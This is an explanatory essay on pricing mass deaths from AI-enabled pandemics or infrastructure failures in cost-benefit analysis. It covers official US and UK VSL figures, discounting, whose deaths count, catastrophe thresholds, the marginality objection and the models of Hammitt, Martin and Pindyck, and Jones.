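# AI catastrophes short of extinction in cost-benefit analysis: pricing mass deaths with the value of a statistical life

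## How governments price a death, and which events are meant

Artificial intelligence could help cause disasters that kill very many people but not everyone. Two kinds stand out. In an engineered pandemic, an AI system helps someone design or release a pathogen. In a failure of vital infrastructure, AI-assisted hacking or a malfunctioning AI system takes down something people cannot live long without, such as the power grid. An event of either kind is AI-enabled if AI makes it more likely or more deadly, even if AI is not the only cause. It is sub-extinction if it leaves a surviving population, even a small one.

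Governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing such events, and many already use cost-benefit analysis for decisions about deaths. It adds up, in money, what a policy costs and what people gain from it. When the gain is a lower chance of dying, analysts price it with the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total a population will pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. To calculate expected deaths, analysts multiply each possible death toll by its probability and add the results. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that kills a million people therefore amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. Road engineers and pollution regulators have used the VSL for decades, but how to apply it to a pandemic that might kill a tenth of humanity is far less settled.

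### What 100,000 small payments add up to

Suppose that a regulation would lower the risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people. Across the group it prevents one death on average, though nobody can tell whose. If the members would pay $100 each, on average, for the safer year, the group as a whole would pay $100 × 100,000, or $10 million, and that total is the group's VSL. The example comes from EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page of questions and answers by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Economists call the most money a person would give up for a stated benefit that person's willingness to pay. With w for the average willingness to pay and Δp for the cut in each person's risk:

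VSL = w / Δp = $100 / 0.00001 = $10 million

The benefit of a life-saving policy is then the VSL multiplied by the number of expected deaths it prevents.

A VSL of $10 million is a rate of exchange between money and small changes in risk. EPA expressly rules out reading it as what anyone would pay to rescue an identified person. Someone who pays $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death would not accept certain death for $10 million, and hardly anyone has $10 million to pay to avoid it. EPA says its own regulations reduce risk by up to 1 in 1,000 per person per year. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, also says that its analysts value reductions in risk rather than life as such. To avoid the confusion, EPA economists proposed in 2010 to drop the word "life" and report a price per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A VSL of $10 million equals $10 per micro-risk. The new name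 would not have changed any results, and the old one is still in use.

### Wages, surveys and the distance from a building site to a pandemic

Most American estimates of the value of a statistical life come from wages. Workers demand more money for dangerous jobs, as Adam Smith argued in 1776. Economists estimate how much more by comparing wages in otherwise similar jobs with different death rates. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, put the average for the US labour market at about $9 million. At that value, a worker whose job carries a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death earns about $900 a year extra, and one at the average risk of 1 in 25,000 earns $360 extra. Economists call this revealed preference, because they infer the price from what people do. They have found similar trade-offs in seat-belt use, the prices of safer used cars and house prices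 near environmental hazards.

The other method is the stated-preference survey, in which people report what they would pay for a described reduction in risk. Viscusi reports that wage-based estimates have been unstable in the United Kingdom, so British policy relies on surveys, mostly about transport safety, while US agencies tend to rely on wage data.

Neither method yields a single fixed value. In Viscusi's account, workers in high-risk jobs have a VSL far below $9 million, while those in low-risk jobs have one of $20 million or more. He also finds statistically significant publication bias, meaning that journals prefer some results to others, but his corrected estimates stay close to the values that agencies use. Viscusi is not neutral, since his own work helped bring the method into government, but his account of how that happened shows how much the choice of value can matter. In 1982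 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a rule on labelling hazardous chemicals. It considered lives too sacred to price, so it counted only the "cost of death", meaning the lost earnings and medical expenses of the dead. By this measure, the costs exceeded the benefits, and the White House budget office rejected the rule. Viscusi redid the analysis with a VSL of $3 million, roughly ten times the "cost of death", and the Reagan administration approved the rule.

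A harder problem for catastrophes is benefits transfer, the economists' term for using a value estimated in one setting to price a risk in another. The wage studies measure how much pay people accept for a small extra chance of a sudden fatal accident at work. Viscusi cites evidence that the same value suits road deaths, which is reassuring but not surprising, since both involve traumatic injuries and many deaths at work are themselves vehicle crashes. The method is already hard to apply to cancer. British guidance doubles the value for cancer deaths, EPA provisionally added 50%, and Viscusi and two co-authors found support for only about 21%. Death in an engineered pandemic resembles a workplace accident even less than death from cancer does, and the wage data do not show whether its price should be higher or lower.

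### The official values in 2026

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, on a page that took effect on 20 March 2026. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million for deaths prevented in 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) would handle much of the response to a pandemic.

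| Body | Central value | Price basis and date | Range for sensitivity tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | base year 2025; effective March 2026 | $7.9–18.5 million (2023 dollars) |
| US Department of Health and Human Services | $14.1 million | 2025 dollars, for 2026; March 2026 | $6.6–21.5 million |
| US Environmental Protection Agency | $7.4 million | 2006 dollars; page updated January 2026 | none on the page |
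| UK Department for Transport | somewhat above £2 million | recent appraisal tables | none given here |

The two departments agree closely, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. Transportation started from $9.1 million for 2012 and HHS from $9.0 million for 2013, and both then scaled the figure up in the same way:

VSL now = VSL in the base year × growth in prices × growth in real incomes

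That procedure raised both values by about 55%. Underneath lie studies of risk choices that are more than a decade old.

EPA's $7.4 million is out of line with the other American figures only because it is in 2006 dollars. Adjusted for inflation, it comes to nearly $12 million, close to the roughly $11.7 million that The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026) gives as the agency's working figure. A tabloid is a weak source for a regulatory parameter, but the inflation adjustment supports its number. The British "value of a prevented fatality" is around a fifth of the American figures, even though it includes lost output and medical costs as well as willingness to pay. Britain is poorer than the United States, but not by enough to explain the whole gap. Much of it probably arises because the British figure is based on surveys and the American ones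 on wages. Pricing a global disaster at the American rate is therefore a choice, and it values each death at about five times the British rate.

The calculations below value each death at $10 million, which is less than the central values of the two US departments but well within their ranges. Using the departments' central values would raise each result by about 40%.

### The American rules for using these values

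Since the early 1980s, presidents have required or encouraged federal agencies to weigh costs against benefits, and Executive Order 12866 requires a formal analysis for rules with an economic impact of $100 million or more. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews such rules, sets the method in Circular A-4. In November 2023, OMB replaced the 2003 version of the circular with a longer one that lowered the discount rate and allowed more consideration of effects abroad. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to other final rules from 1 January 2025. OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, which is now in force and which Kearsley cites as the current guidance for HHS.

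Spending programmes come under a separate document, Circular A-94. On 8 April 2025 the OMB director, Vought (2025), also revoked the 2023 edition of this circular and reinstated the 1992 edition, in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. A safety rule for AI developers would fall under Circular A-4, while a federal programme to stockpile masks or screen orders of synthetic DNA would fall under Circular A-94. Agencies may therefore follow different instructions when they assess two ways of preventing the same AI-enabled deaths.

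The administration has also reduced the number of decisions that need an analysis. According to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, an OMB memo of October 2025 drops the requirement when an agency repeals a rule that it judges "facially unlawful". In *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Shapiro (2025), a former OMB analyst, suggests that such instructions may end an era in which presidents of both parties felt bound to respect cost-benefit analysis. He worries that a later president who favours regulation will now have little reason to require detailed analysis of strict rules either.

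In January 2026, EPA suspended its use of the VSL for two pollutants, fine particles (PM2.5) and ozone, but kept it as the default for everything else. Its final rule on gas turbine emissions, published on 15 January, put no dollar value on the health benefits of reducing the two pollutants. The agency's general advice to use a VSL of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars was still on its website on 26 January. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) recounts the outrage that followed reports that EPA had stopped valuing human life, including a New York Times headline that put the new value of a life at zero dollars. It also points out that the Clean Air Act has never made its standards depend on such sums. EPA's press secretary told reporters that the agency still considers health effects but will assign them no dollar amount until further notice, according to KIOS's *The EPA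 is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026).

EPA's reasoning is a bigger threat to catastrophe policy than the rule itself. The agency argued that its earlier figures gave "a false sense of precision", according to the rule as quoted in Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*. Yet few causes of death have been studied as much as fine particles. The evidence goes back to a Harvard study of six cities that began in the 1970s, and by EPA's own previous estimates cleaner air has saved more than 230,000 lives a year. If that much uncertainty is enough to exclude a benefit from the analysis, no estimate for an engineered pandemic could be included, while the cost of compliance would still appear in dollars. Richard Revesz, an environmental lawyer at New York University, told KIOS that benefits without a comparable figure are easier to ignore. Joseph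 Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under President Biden, suggested giving a range of estimates instead. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* concludes that EPA has departed from its own guidelines and from OMB's. EPA is right that a single number can look more certain than it is, and this is a bigger problem for pandemics than for fine particles. But that is a reason to report a range, because leaving the figure out gives readers even less information than a single number would.

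### Deaths prevented later

Policies cost money now and prevent deaths over many years. Discounting converts a later benefit into its value today. At an annual rate r, a benefit B that arrives after t years counts as B / (1 + r)^t. The 2003 circular asks analysts to use both 3%, roughly the rate at which households trade present for future consumption, and 7%, roughly the pre-tax return on private capital. The 2023 revision had replaced both with a default of 2%. The results for one death prevented, at a VSL of $10 million, are as follows.

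| Years until the death is prevented | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $8.2 million | $7.4 million | $5.1 million |
| 30 | $5.5 million | $4.1 million | $1.3 million |
| 100 | $1.4 million | $520,000 | $11,500 |

Part of this shrinkage comes from holding the VSL constant. People pay more for safety as they grow richer, and HHS assumes its VSL will rise by 1.117% a year in real terms. With that growth, preventing a death 30 years from now is worth about $14 million at that time, or $5.7 million today at a 3% discount rate, compared with $4.1 million today if the VSL stays constant.

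A higher discount rate lowers the price put on later deaths, but it raises the value of a life-year, which some analyses use instead of counting deaths. Kearsley derives this value by dividing the VSL by the discounted years a person has left. A 40-year-old American can expect 40.7 more years, which shrink to 23.1 when discounted at 3% and 13.7 at 7%. Dividing the same $14.1 million VSL by these figures gives $611,000 per life-year at 3% and $1,030,000 at 7%.

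The choice of discount rate matters more over longer horizons. Over the next ten years, the period for which people can say anything useful about AI, raising the rate from 3% to 7% cuts the benefit of prevention by about a third. This is a small difference compared with the disagreement about how likely the events are, since informed estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more. Over a century, the same change cuts the benefit by a factor of 45 and matters more than nearly everything else in the calculation.

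### Whose deaths count

Air pollution rules mostly protect people in the country that pays for them, but a pandemic would cross borders. Whom to count, a minor choice for most regulation, therefore becomes one of the largest in the analysis. Under the 2003 circular, US agencies focus on effects on citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. The 2023 revision gave analysts more freedom to count foreigners. Conservative critics objected, including CPAC, the organisation behind the Conservative Political Action Conference, which complained that global benefits would be set against costs that only Americans would bear. HHS has had a supplement on international effects since 2021, listed in its *Regulatory Analysis*, so its analysts can consider the question even under the 2003 circular.

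A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 830 million of the world's 8.3 billion people. A programme that lowered the chance of such a pandemic by one in a million would prevent 830 expected deaths. If the pandemic struck all countries equally, about 35 of those deaths would be in the United States. At $10 million per death, the programme is worth $8.3 billion to an analyst who counts everyone and $350 million to one who counts only Americans. If it costs $1 billion, its benefits exceed its cost only when the analysis includes deaths abroad.

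If everyone's death counts, the analyst must also decide whether to use the same VSL for every country. Willingness to pay rises with income, and Viscusi reports a median VSL of about $1.4 million in studies with Indian data, against $7 million for the United States, both in year-2000 dollars. Using each country's own value gives less weight to the deaths of poor people. Using the American value for everyone treats people equally, but it no longer reflects willingness to pay, since most of the world could not pay at that rate.

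Within their own borders, agencies have mostly settled on the same monetary value for every life, often after public controversy. The EPA once tested a version of a clean-air proposal that valued people over 65 at 37% less than others, but dropped it after an outcry over the "senior discount". In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* (2026), valued children at twice the adult rate. The commission withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026, citing the risk of lawsuits and the appearance of inflated benefits, among other reasons (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 2026).

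An analysis of deaths in 2060 will routinely count some people who are not alive in 2026, because it uses the projected population for that year. It does not count the loss of people who would never exist because a catastrophe had killed their would-be ancestors. For longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, this loss is the main reason to fear extinction. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that a democratic government cannot base policy on this loss, because many voters reject the premise that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, and a government that accepted it would have to impose extreme sacrifices on the living for minuscule reductions in risk. Although both philosophers are sympathetic to longtermism, they base their case for prevention on the interests of the present generation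 alone.

Counting only people alive today caps the possible death toll at about 8.3 billion. Extinction is then ten times as bad as the death of a tenth of humanity, whereas longtermists consider it incomparably worse.

### How large an event has to be

Legislators and forecasters use the word "catastrophe" for events that differ in size by a factor of more than 100 million. Legislators set the lowest thresholds. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 act on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a developer's most advanced models materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, also sets its threshold in the tens, though the version the legislature first passed set it at 100. A low threshold makes sense in a statute meant to make companies look for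 danger early. California's two thresholds imply a rough exchange rate of $20 million of damage per casualty, which is above every central VSL in official American use, though the casualties include the seriously injured.

Forecasters use higher death thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good records of prediction, used 100,000 deaths in a 2025 study of human-caused epidemics. For its earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, it defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The forecasting site Metaculus has a similar question about a 10% fall in population. The world adds around 70 million people a year, so a net fall of 10% over five years would take noticeably more than 830 million additional deaths unless births collapse too. Shulman and Thornley reserve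 the term "global catastrophe" for events that kill at least 5 billion people.

| Threshold | Share of people alive today | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | less than one in 100 million | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar |
| More than 100,000 deaths | about one in 83,000 | Forecasting Research Institute, on human-caused epidemics |
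| 10% of humanity within five years | one in ten | Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament; Metaculus, for a fall in population |
| At least 5 billion deaths | about 60% | Shulman and Thornley |
| Extinction: fewer than 5,000 survivors | practically everyone | Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament |

A study that counts only events killing at least 10% of humanity would leave out Covid-19, the 1918 influenza and the Second World War. Covid-19 killed somewhere between 7 million people, on the confirmed count, and more than 20 million, on estimates of excess deaths. Either figure is well under 1% of humanity. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million, close to 3% of the people then alive, and even the highest common estimate of 100 million comes to about 5%. The Second World War killed around 3%. An AI-enabled pandemic as deadly as all three together might also be left out, and it would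 have to be several times deadlier still to count in a study that starts at 5 billion deaths.

The choice of threshold affects probabilities just as much. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, the median participant gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley also use, puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5% and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which excludes any disaster from which humanity eventually recovers, even if it kills billions and the recovery takes many millennia. His 3% estimate for engineered pandemics also covers only existential catastrophes,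 and Shulman and Thornley note that the figure for pandemics that kill 5 billion people must be higher. An analyst who treats an existential-risk estimate as the total risk from a hazard therefore assigns no value to preventing recoverable disasters.

Low thresholds have the opposite defect. They include nearly every catastrophe but give little idea of how bad it would be. Suppose that experts put the annual chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1%. That implies at least 1,000 expected deaths a year, or $10 billion at a VSL of $10 million. But if epidemics above the threshold kill 10 million people on average, the same 1% implies 100,000 expected deaths a year, or $1 trillion. A tenth of humanity is more than 8,000 times as many people as 100,000. Covid-19, the 1918 influenza and both world wars all fall between those two levels, and none of the thresholds in the table divides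 that range.

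## Can the value of a statistical life be multiplied by a mass death toll?

Many economists object to pricing a catastrophe by multiplying its death toll by the VSL. The VSL is estimated from small risks, around 1 in 10,000 a year, whereas a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population exposes everyone to a risk a thousand times larger. The amount people will pay for each further reduction in risk changes as they buy more, so a price that holds for tiny risks need not hold for huge ones. Economists call this a problem of marginality, because the VSL is the price of the next small reduction in risk, not the average price of all reductions.

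The totals seem to show that the value of a statistical life (VSL) can't be multiplied by a mass death toll. A pandemic that killed 10% of 330 million Americans would kill 33 million people. At $10 million each, the loss would be $330 trillion, more than ten times what the US economy produces in a year. For all 8.3 billion people alive today, the total is $83 quadrillion. Even with half the VSL and the year 2000's population of 6 billion, it is $30 quadrillion. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) value the whole US population this way at about $3,000 trillion, and compare that with the present value of American output over the next 40 years, roughly $800 trillion. Willingness to pay cannot exceed what people have, so none of these totals can be a willingness to pay.

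### What has to be small

Each premise of the objection is true, but the conclusion holds only for a policy that would remove the whole danger at a stroke. The number that has to be small is the change in each person's chance of dying. The size of the death toll does not matter by itself:

change in each person's risk = cut in the event's probability × share of people it kills

Suppose a programme lowers the chance of a pandemic that kills 10% of the population by 0.1 percentage points, from 2% to 1.9%. Each person's risk of death falls by 0.001 × 0.10, or 1 in 10,000, which is an ordinary size for a VSL study. *Valuing COVID Mortality Risks*, a page from Harvard's Center for Health Decision Science, uses a 1 in 10,000 cut in the chance of dying next year as its example of the small changes in risk on which the VSL is based. Among 330 million Americans, the programme prevents 33,000 expected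 deaths, worth $330 billion at $10 million each. That is $1,000 per person, which is a lot for a public programme but well within what the country could pay.

The same cut in the probability of extinction lowers each person's risk by 0.001 × 1, or 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the reduction for the sub-extinction event, and at the top of the range EPA gives for its own regulations. For an equal cut in probability, then, the VSL is more reliable for a sub-extinction event than for extinction.

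Deaths might fall unevenly. If all the victims came from one identifiable fifth of the population, members of that group would face a 50% chance of death in the event. The programme would lower their risk by 1 in 2,000, which is still a small change, and would not lower anyone else's. Only a very lethal event or a very effective programme would push the reduction in individual risk beyond the range in which the VSL works.

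### How quickly the price falls

During Covid-19, economists had to decide where that range ends. In 2020, some still multiplied the value of a statistical life by the number of deaths that social distancing was expected to prevent. Greenstone and Nigam put the benefit of three to four months of moderate distancing at $8 trillion, and Thunström and colleagues put its net benefit at $5 trillion, more than a fifth of American GDP. Hammitt (2020) recounts both estimates in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* and asks how far such figures overstate what people would pay.

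His starting point is the standard model behind the VSL, in which a person weighs money against the chance of surviving the year. Two things lower the price as someone buys more safety. The buyer has less money left, so each further dollar is harder to give up. The buyer is also more likely to live to need that money. For someone who already has a 99% chance of surviving the year, the second effect can lower the VSL by no more than 1%, so nearly all of the fall comes from running out of money. If the VSL rises in proportion to wealth, and money left behind at death is worth nothing to the person who dies, the most that person would pay for an increase δ in the chance of survival is

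v(δ) = w × [1 − (1 + δ/s)^(−sV/w)]

where w is wealth, s the initial chance of survival and V the ordinary VSL. Hammitt sets w at $60,000, about the median income of an American household, s at 0.99 and V at $10 million. The formula also works in reverse, for the compensation a person would demand to accept an added risk, and the last column of the table gives the result of that calculation.

| Cut in each person's risk | Policy that would achieve it | Simple multiplication | Most a person would pay | Payment per expected death | Compensation demanded per expected death |
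|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 points off the chance of a 10%-mortality event | $1,000 | $992 | $9.9 million | $10.1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 points off the chance of extinction | $10,000 | $9,210 | $9.2 million | $10.9 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 point off the chance of extinction | $100,000 | $48,600 | $4.9 million | $26 million |

At a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, multiplying the VSL by the risk overstates willingness to pay by less than 1%. At 1 in 1,000 the error is about 9%, which is much smaller than the uncertainty about the VSL itself. At 1 in 100 multiplication gives twice the true figure, and at higher risks the person's budget limits what they can pay. If every American had $60,000 and gave up all of it, the total would be about $20 trillion, or 6% of the $330 trillion that multiplication gives for the loss of a tenth of the population.

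The compensation people would demand per expected death, by contrast, rises with the size of the risk. On these assumptions, someone asked to accept an extra 1 in 100 risk of death would want $26 million per expected death, more than five times what the same person would pay to eliminate such a risk. The usual objection that multiplication exaggerates the value of preventing catastrophe therefore assumes that the people at risk should pay for their own safety. If they have a right not to be endangered, the $10 million figure is too low for large risks. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, the two measures are almost the same, so an analyst doesn't need to settle the question of rights.

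Hammitt finds his own result for the largest risk implausible. It implies that a typical American household with an income of about $60,000 would give up $48,600 to escape a 1 in 100 risk, when it spends $54,000 a year, including $18,600 on housing and $7,200 on food. The payment per expected death could also fall more steeply than the table shows. If the VSL rises with the cube of wealth, at the high end of existing estimates, the payment drops to $8.0 million at 1 in 1,000 and $3.1 million at 1 in 100. People may also refuse to spend more than a fixed share of their income on safety. But even if the VSL rose with the tenth power of wealth, far above anything studies have found, the payment at 1 in 10,000 would still be $9.3 million.

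There is little direct evidence on large risks. Hammitt cites a survey by Shrime and colleagues in which Americans imagined that they had a fatal disease and chose between treatments with different chances of cure and of bankruptcy. On average, they valued an increase in the chance of cure five times as much as an equal increase in the chance of staying solvent. That suggests people would pay ruinous sums to survive. But some answers were incoherent. About a tenth of respondents fell into a group that preferred either cure or solvency alone to having both.

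Later epidemic studies address the problem in different ways. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* scales the VSL down because the annual risks of death it considers change by nearly 1 in 100. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* keeps the standard values but acknowledges that people could not have afforded the sums those values imply for removing the whole COVID-19 risk in 2021. It adds the marginality reply that vaccination removed only part of that risk.

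People are also bad at pricing very small risks, and many programmes would reduce the risk of an AI-enabled pandemic by much less than 0.1 percentage points. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) notes that in many surveys, the amounts people say they would pay vary too little with the size of the risk reduction, possibly because the reductions are too small to mean anything to them. Richard Posner, the American judge and legal scholar, concluded that people pay disproportionately little to avoid the smallest risks. When he weighed the remote chance that a particle accelerator would destroy the Earth, he valued each life at only $50,000.

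Posner's discount for very small risk changes would make the value of prevention depend on how a government divides its budget. A hundred programmes that each lower everyone's risk by 1 in a million together lower it by about 1 in 10,000. The government would value them at $10 million per expected death if it assessed them as one package, but at a small fraction of that if it assessed them separately, though they save the same people. The standard model doesn't support such a discount, because its price per unit of risk approaches the VSL as the change in risk shrinks. Using the ordinary VSL for very small changes is more consistent, even if no survey can confirm it.

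### Turning deaths into lost consumption

Economists need a model of how well-being depends on both money and survival, rather than multiplication, to price a large reduction in risk or the removal of a whole threat. Martin and Pindyck built such a model for pandemics, later published in *The Economic Journal*. It covers two kinds of disaster, which strike at random and independently of each other. One kind reduces everyone's consumption by some fraction but kills nobody, like a severe recession. The other kills a random fraction of the population and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged, roughly as the 1918 influenza did. Willingness to pay here means the largest share of consumption that society would give up, now and in every future year, to eliminate one or both threats.

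The hard step is to say how bad death is in the same units as lost income. Economists commonly write a person's well-being from consumption C as C^(1−η) / (1−η), where η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people become richer. Estimates of η usually lie between 2 and 5. In that range the formula gives no usable value for the dead, because well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Martin and Pindyck use the VSL to fill the gap. Studies put it at 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime consumption, with an average of about 7. If s stands for this multiple, a death is as bad as a fall in a living person's consumption from C to εC, where

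ε = [1 + s(η − 1)]^(1/(1−η))

With s = 7 and η = 2, ε is 1/8, so a death counts as much as the permanent loss of 88% of someone's consumption.

From there the model can convert a mass death into a loss shared by everyone. If a fraction φ of the population dies, the equivalent fall in everyone's consumption is

1 − [1 + sφ(η − 1)]^(1/(1−η))

For small φ, this is close to s × φ, the result of multiplying by the VSL. For larger φ, it diverges from s × φ, and it never reaches 100%.

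| Share of population killed | Simple multiplication (7 × share) | Equivalent loss of consumption, η = 2 | Equivalent loss of consumption, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 5%, about the toll of the 1918 influenza | 35% | 26% | 21% |
| 10% | 70% | 41% | 31% |
| 50% | 350% | 78% | 56% |
| 100% | 700% | 88% | 64% |

In this model, the certain death of a tenth of the population is as bad as a permanent fall of 31% to 41% in everybody's living standards. That loss is enormous but possible, whereas multiplying the value of a statistical life by the number of deaths gives a figure that soon exceeds everything people will ever consume.

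The bottom rows are less trustworthy than the top ones. Martin and Pindyck remark that most people would far rather live on a quarter of their normal consumption than die, but at η = 3, the value in their main results, the formula makes the two about equally bad. A VSL estimated from small risks therefore seems to put too low a price on death when the model extends it to large risks, which is the opposite of the error that critics of multiplication complain about.

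Willingness to pay depends on how often pandemics strike and how many people they kill. The low-risk scenario has one pandemic every 50 years on average, with a mean death rate of 4%, roughly the American toll in 1918. It implies a 14% chance of at least one pandemic in the next 20 years that kills 4% or more of the population, and by the same formula about a 3% chance of one that kills 10% or more. The high-risk scenario doubles the frequency, because epidemiologists argue that major pandemics have become more likely. The authors acknowledge that both scenarios are speculative, and neither includes a separate term for engineered pathogens.

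With η = 3 and s = 7, society would give up about 10% of its consumption every year to eliminate pandemics in the low-risk scenario and 18% in the high-risk one. The lower end of the paper's results comes to around $1 trillion a year for the United States in 2018, when the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion. These figures are upper limits on what prevention is worth, not estimates of its cost. Studies cited in the paper suggest that much cheaper measures could remove a large part of the risk.

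The estimates depend heavily on the VSL. Lowering s from 7 to 3 roughly halves the willingness to pay. Martin and Pindyck accept that adding up individual VSLs overstates what a society would pay to save very many lives, but with s at only 2 or 3 they still find a willingness to pay of 4% to 9% of consumption, or $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year.

Plain multiplication gives about twice the 10% figure. In the low-risk scenario, pandemics kill an average of 8 in 10,000 people a year. At $10 million per death, removing that risk is worth $8,000 per person per year, or about 20% of average American consumption in 2017, which was $41,000. The objection that a VSL applies only to small changes in risk explains little of the difference, because even eliminating pandemics like that of 1918 is a nearly marginal change when the risk is spread over many years. Discounting explains more. The model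 discounts future consumption at 8% a year, which makes a lifetime of consumption worth about 12.5 years' consumption today, while the comparison with official VSLs counts 40 years.

The paper's model treats deaths and economic losses as independent events, so it understates disasters that cause both. The paper appeared in July 2019 and assumes that pandemics barely affect the economy, which Covid-19 later disproved. A failure of the power grid would also kill and impoverish people at the same time.

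### Why large programmes cannot be judged one at a time

In that model, each threat affects the willingness to pay to avert the other, even though neither makes the other more likely. The background risk of severe recessions accounts for between a third and two-fifths of the willingness to pay to avert pandemics. A society that may become poorer suffers more from each further loss, so it will give up a larger share of its consumption to avoid one.

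Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, had already shown how this affects cost-benefit analysis. Their simplest example has two disasters, each certain to halve consumption at a future date unless society averts it. If only one disaster existed, people would give up 33% of their consumption, both today and at that date, to avert it. If both existed, they would give up 40% to avert just one. They would give up 60% to avert both, rather than 80% (40% for each), because anyone who has already sacrificed 40% finds further sacrifices much more painful.

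If averting each disaster costs 35% of consumption, both projects pass when judged separately, because each is worth 40%. But once society has paid for one, averting the other is worth only 33% of what remains, which is less than it costs. Welfare is therefore highest if society averts only one. It is also not always right to start with the disaster for which the benefit of averting it most exceeds the cost. In another of their examples, with three disasters, the best choice is to avert the two lesser ones and leave the one that a sequential approach would have tackled first.

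None of this is a problem for an agency with a small programme, because the usual rule works when projects are very small relative to the economy and not too numerous. A $1 billion programme costs less than 0.004% of American output. But if governments treat AI-enabled pandemics, grid failures and extinction as separate problems and approve a programme costing several per cent of GDP for each, every programme could pass its own test even though the set as a whole fails. The same reasoning limits the reply to the marginality objection. A cut of 1 in 10,000 in each person's risk is marginal, but a hundred such cuts adopted together amount to 1 in 100, and the payment per expected death is then half as large.

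### From Covid-19 to spending on AI risk

In *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) estimated that a society would give up 41% of one year's consumption to avoid all the deaths from a pandemic that would kill 0.81% of the population, and 28% if it would kill 0.44%. The mortality rate in the worse case is 84% higher, but the willingness to pay is only 46% higher. Martin and Pindyck's curve bends by a similar amount at η = 2, but here the bend appears at death rates below 1% because people pay for the whole reduction out of a single year's consumption. A later paper by one of the three gives the lower result as 28% of GDP, but consumption is about two-thirds of GDP in the United States, so the figure is nearer 18% of GDP.

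The later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), applies the same approach to AI. It begins with multiplication. If advanced AI brings a 1% risk of death and a life is worth $10 million, each American should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove the risk, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Multiplication starts to fail here. On Hammitt's assumptions, the same person would pay about $48,600, though someone who could spread the payments over a decade might pay more.

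Jones then builds a model in which society spends money for a period, usually ten years, at the end of which extinction either happens or does not. Spending lowers the risk, with diminishing returns. His rule for the best share of income to spend, s, is

s / (1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (risk of extinction) × (value of remaining life)

Effectiveness here is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is the VSL divided by a year's consumption, or about 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. Jones presents this as a cautious first estimate.

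The full model gives much larger numbers. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third of the runs. These figures ignore future generations.

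Jones's headline spending shares are inconsistent with his own inputs. He values eliminating the whole removable part of the risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would total 158% of one year's GDP and eliminate only two-thirds of that part. With GDP at $85,000 per person, the programme would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. That is roughly $40 million per expected death prevented, four times the VSL he starts from. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the equations, which compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the well-being lost in only one of those years. The paper is dated March 2025 and marked version 0.5.

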